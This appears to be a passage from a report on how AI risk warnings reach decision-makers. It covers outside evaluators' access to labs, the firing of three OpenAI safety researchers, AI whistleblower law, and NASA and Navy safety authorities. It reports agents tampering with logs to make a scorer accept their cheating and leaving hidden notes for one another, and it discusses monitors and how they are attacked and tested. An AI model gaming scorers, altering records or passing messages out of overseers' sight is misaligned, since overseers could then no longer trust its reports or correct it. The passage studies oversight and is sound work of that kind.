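METR tried a broader kind of access in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might cause harm on purpose. It examined what damage the agents could do, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought. METR also reviewed non-public evidence about how the companies controlled their agents.

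METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR says they had no editorial control. It also says that, except where noted in the report, it redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

METR's statement is useful, but it covers only evidence that METR saw and left out. METR could not make the same promise about evidence a company never showed it. An evaluator can discover such gaps by asking employees or searching internal systems, which is the main reason access to both matters.

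The review also assessed the companies only between February 16 and March 16. OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another on May 12, a week before METR published the review, so better access during the assessment could not have revealed the notes.

Even with good access, an evaluator may find that the company's own evidence is weak. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing made it poor evidence of the overall level of risk. More survey responses of the same kind would not have solved this. Anthropic's report also made no claims about Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

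The review shows that METR will criticize a company it depends on for access. METR has also made favorable judgments, finding that Anthropic's redactions to an earlier risk report were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately (METR, 2025).

### Two ways of letting evaluators in

METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's monitoring system under strict terms in a summer pilot. Someone accompanied the two researchers on site, and they worked on OpenAI computers that never left the building. They had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The researchers were not free to disclose those redactions, so readers could not tell how much was missing.

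The separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack was more open on this point. Wijk and colleagues stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* still refused to call it independent, since OpenAI could redact text and refuse future access. The investigators' statement addresses much of the concern about redaction, but the concern about future access applies to any arrangement that a company can end at will.

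On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic announced its terms on October 15. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) give the details.

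OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. Apollo Research's terms are the most fully described. They appear in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in statements reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Level of risk, incidents and company practices | Whether models subvert their developers' control, for agreed claims, models and periods |
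| Access to systems | Company computers, office space and internal tools, roughly on a par with Anthropic's own risk teams | Relevant code, training data, rewards, monitoring systems and selected checkpoints |
| Left out | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds as technically infeasible, a security risk or intellectual property |
| Talking to staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
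| Publishing what staff say | No special rule reported | Only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Redactions | Narrow categories defined in advance; no veto on publication | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| Explaining the limits | METR may describe the redactions and say whether they were justified | Apollo may explain how redactions and refused attestations affect its conclusions |

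OpenAI's other three agreements have narrower aims. METR will look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a research lab, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks more like contract work than an outside assessment.

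The attestation rule affects warnings most directly. Suppose an engineer tells someone from Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo finds proof elsewhere. The rule has a sensible purpose, because a casual remark may be wrong and publishing it could damage OpenAI's reputation. But without other proof, Apollo has to seek confirmation from the company the engineer was worried about. Apollo's right to report a refusal is a real safeguard, though readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

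According to WXPR, if someone who is not on the list of approved employees approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. OpenAI therefore has to predict who will know something relevant. The 9/11 Commission criticized the need-to-know principle for assuming that such predictions are possible. Von Arx also objected that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where they might learn what employees were worried about without knowing whom to ask.

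Other critics compared the agreements with Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) noted that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team, and that METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's September statement an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but agreed that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise.

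OpenAI told the broadcaster NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It pointed out that assessors can ask to talk to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Her claim seems fair, if limited, because Apollo will have training checkpoints and rewards, which a test of the finished model lacks.

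Anthropic's terms give METR a better chance of finding something it was not looking for, but they also have limits. Anthropic withholds model architectures from METR for fear of leaks, although a change in architecture can make a model's reasoning harder to follow. Clubic reports that Anthropic will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when they really matter to an assessment, but an evaluator may not know that they matter until she has seen them.

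Not every evaluator has the right to publish without a veto. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though one person said Anthropic had become more open as talks went on.

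Team size also limits how much evaluators can read. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team of six would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replied that banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Bank examiners also work for a regulator, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. METR takes no payment for these assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, but it accepts access and computing credit from the companies it assesses.

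### When a model writes the summary

No evaluator can read all the evidence, even with full access, so models now read and summarize much of it. Anthropic and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack both relied on models for this. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the AI agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

March and Simon's uncertainty absorption applies here too, since a reader gets a conclusion and seldom goes back to the evidence. But a manager who compares a hundred engineers' summaries of their own work may notice a problem, because the engineers make different mistakes. If one model writes all hundred summaries, it may leave the same thing out of each, and their agreement makes the result look more reliable than it is.

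A model might also hide something on purpose. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents tried to tamper with logs to make the scorer accept their cheating. In October, METR warned that AI systems could start covering up evidence of misbehavior, and recommended that companies treat the tools that record what models do as security-critical infrastructure. If a model can alter a record before another model summarizes it, even an accurate summary of that record will mislead the reader.

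Labs' disclosures about their checks mostly concern monitors, the models that raise alerts, rather than the summaries people read afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested their monitors on this year's incidents. METR has spent three weeks attacking the monitoring systems at each company, and OpenAI has tentatively agreed to another such exercise. Apollo will study whether OpenAI could detect a model's reasoning about subversion, which is part of the model's monitorability (how well others can tell what it is doing). Much less is public about whether anyone compares AI-written summaries with the transcripts behind them, how often, or how many errors they find.

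A lab can test how well a model catches misbehavior by adding transcripts of misbehavior that staff have already confirmed to the ones the model reviews. If the lab adds 50 and the model catches 40, the lab can estimate that the model catches about 80%, with a plausible range of 67% to 89%. Staff need to check only 50 results instead of rereading thousands of transcripts. This works better than comparing a small random sample, which would probably miss rare cases, as it would have with Anthropic's test runs.

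The estimate holds only if the planted cases are as hard to spot as the real ones. Staff can plant only the kinds of misbehavior they already know about, and few would have thought of agents writing messages to one another as folder names. If the lab uses one model to write the planted cases and a related model to summarize them, a blind spot they share will not lower the score.

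## How free are lab employees to pass risk information on?

Some of what an evaluator needs to know is never written down. An engineer may know that her team rushed a test, or that the colleague who built a monitor doesn't trust it. She is unlikely to put this in a report, because she can't prove it and doesn't know who would care. She is more likely to mention it in conversation, where the other person can ask a question she hadn't thought of. In 2001, an FBI analyst found the CIA's cables about two future hijackers after a colleague suggested she look for them.

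Informal contact also has drawbacks. It depends on who knows whom, as when a bug report to OpenAI got attention only after an analyst contacted friends at the company. It leaves no record, so it is hard to prove later that someone gave a warning. A casual remark can also reveal a training method.

An unclear confidentiality rule can stop more conversations than it forbids, because people who can't tell where the limit is tend to stay well inside it. Fear of dismissal makes them more cautious still. As an invented example, suppose each person who knows about a fault has a 60% chance of mentioning it to someone who would see its importance. If five people know and act independently, the chance that at least one mentions it is 99%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 20%, the chance for five people falls to 67%, while a fault known to only one person has a 20% chance of being mentioned. Fear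 therefore reduces the chance of a warning most when few people know about the fault, and need-to-know rules make that situation more common. The real drop for five people could be larger, because one frightening event can silence all of them.

### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on October 1, 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't monitor. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases and had signed a public letter calling for slower AI development.

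The Wall Street Journal published a detailed account in late October, which Hindustan Times also ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. That summer, staff at several companies were discussing new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less of its reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorized him to speak with Greenblatt about it, and that he then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

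People at OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outside groups, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor for the investigation. Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's Slack and through Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

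On September 1 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. To find the source, OpenAI's security team called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete themselves. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

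The researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on October 8 and posted their own accounts on X. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* quotes several of the posts.

| | Reason the researcher reports hearing | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR in the wrong way, through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation |
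| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

All three say they never shared confidential information outside the company, and that OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues add that they had no reason to leak to The Information, because its article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard a rumor that they had shared a board-level memo, but they say OpenAI never raised that allegation with them.

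OpenAI's research leaders replied on October 9 in a statement that Financial Express reproduced. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns and would stay forgiving of good-faith mistakes. They gave few details, saying the company generally keeps employment matters private.

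OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator, KJZZ reported. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the mailbox itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

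Both sides accept that the researchers talked to outside safety experts, partly over Signal. Both say they want models that people can monitor and outside assessors inside the company. They disagree about whether the rules were clear and whether the three researchers broke them. Both may be partly right about the rules, because a company can have a clear policy against sharing model designs without telling its contact person which app he may use to talk to an investigator.

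OpenAI has not described the violations and the chats have been deleted, so outsiders cannot check either. If the chats were harmless, the researchers also lost the best evidence in their favor.

### Retaliation and silence

Balesni wrote that OpenAI fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). This claim has some support, because all three were outspoken and two had helped investigate an incident that embarrassed the company. But speaking out alone was not enough to get someone fired, since 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on slowing AI development. In a post quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Balesni later wrote that part of him wished it had been only a badly run investigation mixed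 with paranoia and lack of sleep. The public evidence does not establish why OpenAI fired them.

The letter also claims that the firings have made colleagues afraid to speak. This could be true even if OpenAI is right about every violation. An employee who doesn't know which acts broke the rules can't tell whether her own conversations with evaluators are safe, so the cautious choice is to stop them. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. If he is right, other employees have probably used them too. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt without discussing anyone's case by explaining how staff may work with outside organizations, as the letter requested.

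Firing people to silence critics would be withholding warnings on purpose. But if OpenAI punished real violations and colleagues then kept quiet out of caution, nobody intended the loss of information, and that would be closer to structural secrecy.

Earlier disputes may have had a similar effect on staff. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. It accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. In both cases, outsiders had only the company's account and the employee's denial.

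Most of the evidence that people have stopped talking comes from the three researchers. Korbak told the Journal that colleagues said they were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This is secondhand, and he has an interest in the dispute. Five sources still spoke to Reuters about OpenAI's security for its November story, though anonymously. OpenAI could compare how many concerns staff raised before and after October 1, but a fall might only mean that there was less to report, so an anonymous survey would be better evidence.

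In their letter, the researchers worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but the company signed an agreement with METR on November 16. Staff at least know that Apollo must involve OpenAI when unapproved employees approach it, but someone worried about her own managers may prefer to say nothing.

Also on November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it "disregarded red flags" and failed to keep its models secure, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*. The lawsuit could reveal internal warnings, because each side can demand relevant documents from the other.

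### Reporting a concern inside the company

A company's internal reporting channel can accept concerns about lawful conduct, because the company decides what the channel covers. Its value depends on who receives a report and whether that person can act on it. Stelling and colleagues found little about either point in the safety policies of twelve companies. The median score for risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, was 20%. A company that adopted the best practices already found among the twelve would have scored 75%.

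The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. The policies often didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto. An employee reading most of them could not tell which senior person had to hear her concern. A company may explain this in internal rules, but outsiders can't hold it to rules they haven't seen.

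### What the law protects

Employees need legal protection most when they don't trust the company's own channel, or have tried it without result. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the risks they feared were legal.

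Sayidali and colleagues, who want Congress to pass a stronger law, call the current rules a patchwork. The last row of the table is a bill that has not become law.

| Law or bill | Does it protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law? |
|---|---|
| Federal Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, if the danger is "substantial and specific", but only for government employees |
| Other federal laws | Generally not; private-sector workers have protection for reporting specific kinds of wrongdoing |
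| State laws in general | Mostly not, with New York as an exception |
| California's SB 53 | Only if the danger is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, if the company has not responded properly to a "substantial and specific danger" |

SB 53's threshold is a poor fit for early warnings. Someone at OpenAI who saw agents leaving notes on a package server in May 2026 would have struggled to argue that this could kill or injure more than 50 people. The law may help in another way. Stelling and colleagues write that it requires large developers to publish a safety policy and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that policy. An employee who reports that her company broke its own policy may therefore be reporting a violation of law. But it is unclear what counts as a violation, and a policy that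 says the company "may consider" doing something is hard to violate.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could take a concern to a regulator, law enforcement, the attorney general or Congress, or, inside the company, to a supervisor or anyone they reasonably believed had the authority to investigate or act. The bill also covers security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, like the ones OpenAI employees complained about for years. No contract could waive these rights.

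Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could sue in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back with double back pay and damages. The bill borrows its burden of proof from an aviation law. The employee would have to show that her report contributed to her dismissal, and the company would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. In a case the bill covered, a company could not meet that burden by citing misconduct without describing it.

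The bill would probably not have covered most of what the October dispute was about. It does not list outside evaluators among the people who can receive a protected report, so Korbak's messages to METR would have fallen outside it unless a court treated METR as working for OpenAI. It also does not protect an engineer who mentions a worry to a colleague on another team if that colleague has no authority to act, even if the colleague is the one person who would understand it. On a strict reading, it might not protect someone who had only just found a danger either, because the company would not yet have failed to respond.

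Congress has not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, although the bill has sponsors from both parties and endorsements from 22 groups, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. It was still pending on November 5 (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). Lawmakers were still negotiating the defense bill at the start of December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If neither Grassley's bill nor the amendment passes before the new Congress meets in January, the sponsors will have to start again.

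States could pass their own protections but face federal opposition. A Utah bill that would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, proposed in the US House, would bar state rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, though one of its two authors now wants to let stricter state laws stand. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would leave whistleblower law to the states, according to a statement by the company's head of federal affairs reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Under that bill, an employee's protection would depend on the state she works in.

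## Does an independent technical authority get unfiltered warnings to the top?

Protecting people who speak up helps only if someone who hears them has the power to act. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators proposed giving that power to an independent technical authority. It would have its own experts, budget and reporting line, be responsible for the technical safety requirements, and be able to refuse exceptions to them. NASA has tried two versions of it, and the US Navy has run its submarine safety program in a similar way since the 1960s.

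### Why NASA's safety offices were silent

Safety units should have challenged the shuttle's managers before the Challenger accident. In 1990 Vaughan argued that they failed because they relied on the organization they were checking to supply their information, staff and money. An outside panel of experts was more independent. But as Vaughan wrote after the Columbia accident, the panel inspected NASA infrequently, and safety staff heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already defined it as serious.

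NASA's safety offices got their money from the programs they oversaw. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces this weakness to 1967, when Congress ordered NASA to set up separate safety offices after a fire killed three astronauts on the ground. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission asked for a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created one at headquarters in July 1986 but did not give its head that authority, and the safety offices at the field centers still got most of their money from the programs. Congress's auditors pointed this out in 1990 and recommended central funding, which NASA never introduced.

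In the 1990s NASA handed much of its safety work to a single contractor and cut mandatory inspections by more than half. The outside panel reviewed the contract in 1996 and found that it had created no unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another team warned that NASA was using past success to justify taking more risk and that its safety organization was not independent enough.

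During Columbia's last flight, safety staff were on the team that assessed the foam strike, in the room where problems were evaluated, and on the team that managed the mission, but they said very little in any of these places.

### What the Board recommended

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's remedy, recommendation 7.5-1, was an authority responsible for all the shuttle's technical requirements. The authority's main duties correspond to ways the shuttle program had filtered warnings.

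| Duty of the authority | What had happened without it |
|---|---|
| Set technical standards and be the only body that can waive them | The manager of the boosters waived his own launch constraint for six flights in a row |
| Decide what counts as an anomaly | The booster project did not class eroded seals as anomalies, and the shuttle program did not log a large foam loss in October 2002 as one |
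| Own the hazard reports and analyze trends | Nobody plotted seal damage against temperature until after Challenger |
| Analyze hazards across the whole vehicle | Responsibility for the foam moved between the offices for the fuel tank and the orbiter, and sometimes neither had it |
| Verify for itself that the shuttle is ready to launch | Senior reviewers relied on the projects' own analysis |

The waivers show why it matters who grants them. The Board counted 3,233 waivers for parts whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and more than a third of them had not been reviewed in ten years. A program manager who grants a waiver is also responsible for launching on time, so he has a reason to think the exception is safe. Rear Admiral Stephen Turcotte, a Board member, told reporters that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins", according to the aviation journalist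 Warwick.

The recommendation therefore also called for NASA headquarters to fund the authority directly and for the authority to have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Otherwise, a manager could respond to an unwelcome finding by cutting funding for later work, or the authority's staff might hesitate to request a test that would delay a launch.

In 2002 a task force had suggested a simpler arrangement that gave an independent safety group one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch. The Board thought this solution was imperfect but agreed that an independent group should be able to stop a flight. A veto at the end of the process works only if the person using it knows what to object to. Arnold Aldrich could have stopped the Challenger launch, but he had never heard of Thiokol's objection. The Board's recommendation gives the authority a role years before a launch, when people decide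 which events to record and which trends to study.

An independent technical authority would make warnings less likely to get lost, because it controls anomaly and hazard reports, and harder to overrule, because it also controls waivers. It would help less with deliberate concealment, because it still needs truthful test results from the people who build the hardware.

### What NASA built

NASA at first built the wrong kind of safety center. Vaughan writes that NASA began designing it after the Board announced that it would recommend a new center, but before NASA knew the details. The resulting NASA Engineering and Safety Center gave the agency what NASA called independent testing, analysis and review. Unlike the old safety offices, it could reexamine a recurring fault that engineers had dismissed. But it did not control the requirements or the waivers, and Vaughan asked how it would overturn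 judgments that programs had held for years.

NASA therefore set up a separate authority in 2005. It appointed senior engineers as "technical warrant holders", each responsible for the standards of one system or engineering discipline. The warrant holders relied on "trusted agents", project engineers who did technical work for them. Many insiders disliked the plan because it did not fit their ideas of who should be accountable for what.

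A task group of outside experts checked the agency's progress before the next launch and concluded that NASA had met 12 of the 15 recommendations due by then, including the one on the independent technical authority. But that recommendation asked only for a detailed plan, so meeting it was little evidence of how the authority would work. In the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, seven members (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005) separately warned that judging the recommendations one at a time could create an impression of accomplishment without giving a comprehensive picture of NASA's effort.

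The most detailed study of the new system came from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005), in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, started from four ways in which the authority could fail:

- It approves something unsafe.
- It blocks something safe, and loses support.
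- It takes too long to decide.
- It decides well, but the decision has too little effect on the hardware.

The team applied these to each part of NASA and listed 250 risks. They then built a computer model of the shuttle program, with linked variables for staffing, launch pressure, maintenance and the authority's credibility. They ran it 200 times, varying the assumptions about the authority by up to 30% in either direction.

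In more than 75% of the simulation runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time, though its influence slowly declined as people came to see safety as a solved problem. In the rest, its influence rose quickly and then collapsed. The authority lost credibility because it had too few resources or too little support, and accidents became frequent. NASA then put more money into safety, but by then nobody was listening to the authority. Its overworked staff began granting large numbers of waivers so that the shuttle could keep flying.

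These percentages depend on how the team chose to make the variables affect one another, so they are not forecasts. A different choice could have produced more or fewer failures. The office that ran the authority also paid for part of the study. The model is more useful for showing what to watch. Waivers accumulate only after risk has begun to rise fast, so they are a poor early warning. The number of problems waiting for investigation rises sooner. Dulac and colleagues also suggested tracking whether the authority could still recruit the best engineers, since staff know which jobs carry influence.

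The study's most important finding, which did not require a simulation, was that warrant holders had separate budgets and managers but their trusted agents did not. The agents also worked for the projects and felt the same pressure over money and deadlines. Much of the safety analysis came from other employees outside the authority. A warrant holder could therefore be completely independent and still receive a filtered account of a problem.

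NASA soon replaced the warrant system. Around 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, it moved technical authority into the engineering organizations of its field centers, with parallel lines for safety and, later, crew health. Engineers who disagree with a program can take a formal dissent up their own line, as far as the administrator if necessary. The move put authority closer to the people who know the hardware. But the centers compete for the programs' work, which brings back some of the dependence the Board had wanted to end.

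The first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule tested this arrangement in 2024. Thrusters failed and helium leaked, and NASA's managers and engineers argued for weeks about whether the two astronauts should come home in the capsule. In August NASA decided to bring it back empty. The doubts had reached the top and prevailed, which did not happen with Challenger in 1986 or Columbia in 2003. But NASA's investigation, released in February 2026, criticized leadership and decision-making as well as the hardware, and some staff described meetings where people who disagreed felt dismissed. A formal route for dissent does not guarantee that people will find it safe or worthwhile to use.

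Leveson, Barrett and colleagues had predicted this kind of trouble in *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture* (2005). They argued that new structures and procedures may lower risk for a while, but that people are very likely to undo them if shared values stay the same. NASA's protections after Challenger had slowly eroded in this way.

### The Navy's submarines

The Board's main model was SUBSAFE, a program the US Navy began two months after the submarine USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. It aims only to keep water out of the hull and to let a submarine reach the surface if water gets in. Each existing submarine had to operate under limits on depth and maneuvers until it passed a new certification.

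SUBSAFE divides power among three groups. A program manager runs the work and answers for cost and schedule. A technical authority is responsible for the requirements, and a separate organization verifies that the program has complied with them. The manager cannot change a requirement or get an exception without approval from both of the other groups.

The Navy's nuclear propulsion program, Naval Reactors, also has practices that help warnings reach the top. Its director serves at least eight years, long enough to outlast most projects and the managers who might resent a refusal. Staff report problems by more than one route and put technical recommendations in writing after other experts have reviewed them. If nobody disagrees with a proposal, managers have to look for its weaknesses themselves. By 2003 the program had taught the lessons of Challenger to more than 5,000 of its own people,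 while NASA had no comparable course.

The Navy counts 16 submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, an average of one every three years. It has lost one since, USS Scorpion in 1968, which was not yet SUBSAFE-certified. If the old rate had continued, the chance of so few losses would be far below one in a million. The Navy clearly became much better at preventing submarine losses. It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from SUBSAFE, because designs, materials and training changed too.

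SUBSAFE has also missed a serious problem. For about three decades, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel for Navy submarines. She pleaded guilty in 2021. The Navy's verifiers had checked the paperwork, but it already contained the false figures when they saw it.

### Britain after the Nimrod crash

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, reached similar conclusions about a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. It found that the aircraft's safety case was badly flawed. The contractor, BAE Systems, had left many hazards unresolved and deliberately did not tell its customer how many. Independent advisers had reviewed the work but had no power to block it.

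The Ministry of Defence created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. It sets the rules for military flying and can check whether units follow them, but named senior commanders remain personally answerable for the risks to their crews. This matches NASA's distinction between owning a standard and owning the risk.

### What a safety record can prove

A long run without an accident is weaker evidence than it seems. Defense Daily's *Shuttle Columbia inquiry offers sobering grist for aviation safety at large* noted that the shuttle had two fatal accidents in 113 flights, or about 1.8%. At that rate, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 65%. NASA had 24 safe flights before Challenger, and that record helped persuade managers that the shuttle was a routine vehicle. After Columbia, the shuttle flew 22 more times without a fatal accident. The chance of that was about two in three even if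 NASA had changed nothing, so those flights can't show whether the technical authority worked.

The Navy's reactors have a far longer record. By 2003 they had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. If accidents happened more often than about once in 1,800 reactor-years, the chance of a record that long would be less than 5%. This is good evidence that the reactors are safe, but it doesn't show which safeguard made them safe.

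The Board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit with about 2,200 technical staff that checks Air Force rockets before launch. The Board gave a failure rate of 2.9% for launches with these checks and 14.6% for commercial launches. The chapter does not give the number of launches, but one failure in 35 and six in 41 would produce those percentages. With numbers that small, a gap at least as large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in twelve. The Air Force and commercial customers may also have flown different rockets.

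Accident counts are therefore a poor way to judge an authority in its early years. Its handling of warnings is more informative, as measured by how many exceptions it refuses, how long its investigations take, and whether it finds problems the program had missed.

### Capture, delay and complacency

An authority can come to think like the program it oversees. Its experts train with the program's engineers, share their assumptions and may hope to work with them again. Separate funding removes one source of pressure, but friendships and shared blind spots remain. Long terms and a second body that checks the authority's decisions both help. Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, recalls that the press attacked the Board's own first members for lack of independence because all of them were affiliated with the government. The Board later added five members, four from universities and one a retired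 business executive.

Critics can also object that the authority is a second bureaucracy. Decisions can be delayed while they wait for its approval, and each new layer makes an organization harder to understand. The Board warned that additional protective layers are not always the best choice. Dulac and colleagues found that an overloaded authority investigates problems less thoroughly, which leads to worse fixes and more problems to investigate. They suggested letting more people make technical decisions. SUBSAFE avoids much of this burden because it has a narrow aim and clear requirements that programs can meet with few exceptions.

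Engineers may also take less care if they believe someone else is responsible for safety. This is a good argument against an office that inspects finished work, but a weaker one against the Navy's technical authority, which stresses every individual's responsibility and leaves the fleet in charge of operating its reactors. The British rule that commanders answer for risk to life guards against the same problem. Neither can prevent an authority from signing off on a danger nobody has recognized, which gives everyone a reason to stop looking.

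### How the labs' safety bodies compare

AI labs have safety bodies with some of these powers. Three of the best documented are OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its safety policy. The table describes them based on policies and announcements from 2024 and 2025.

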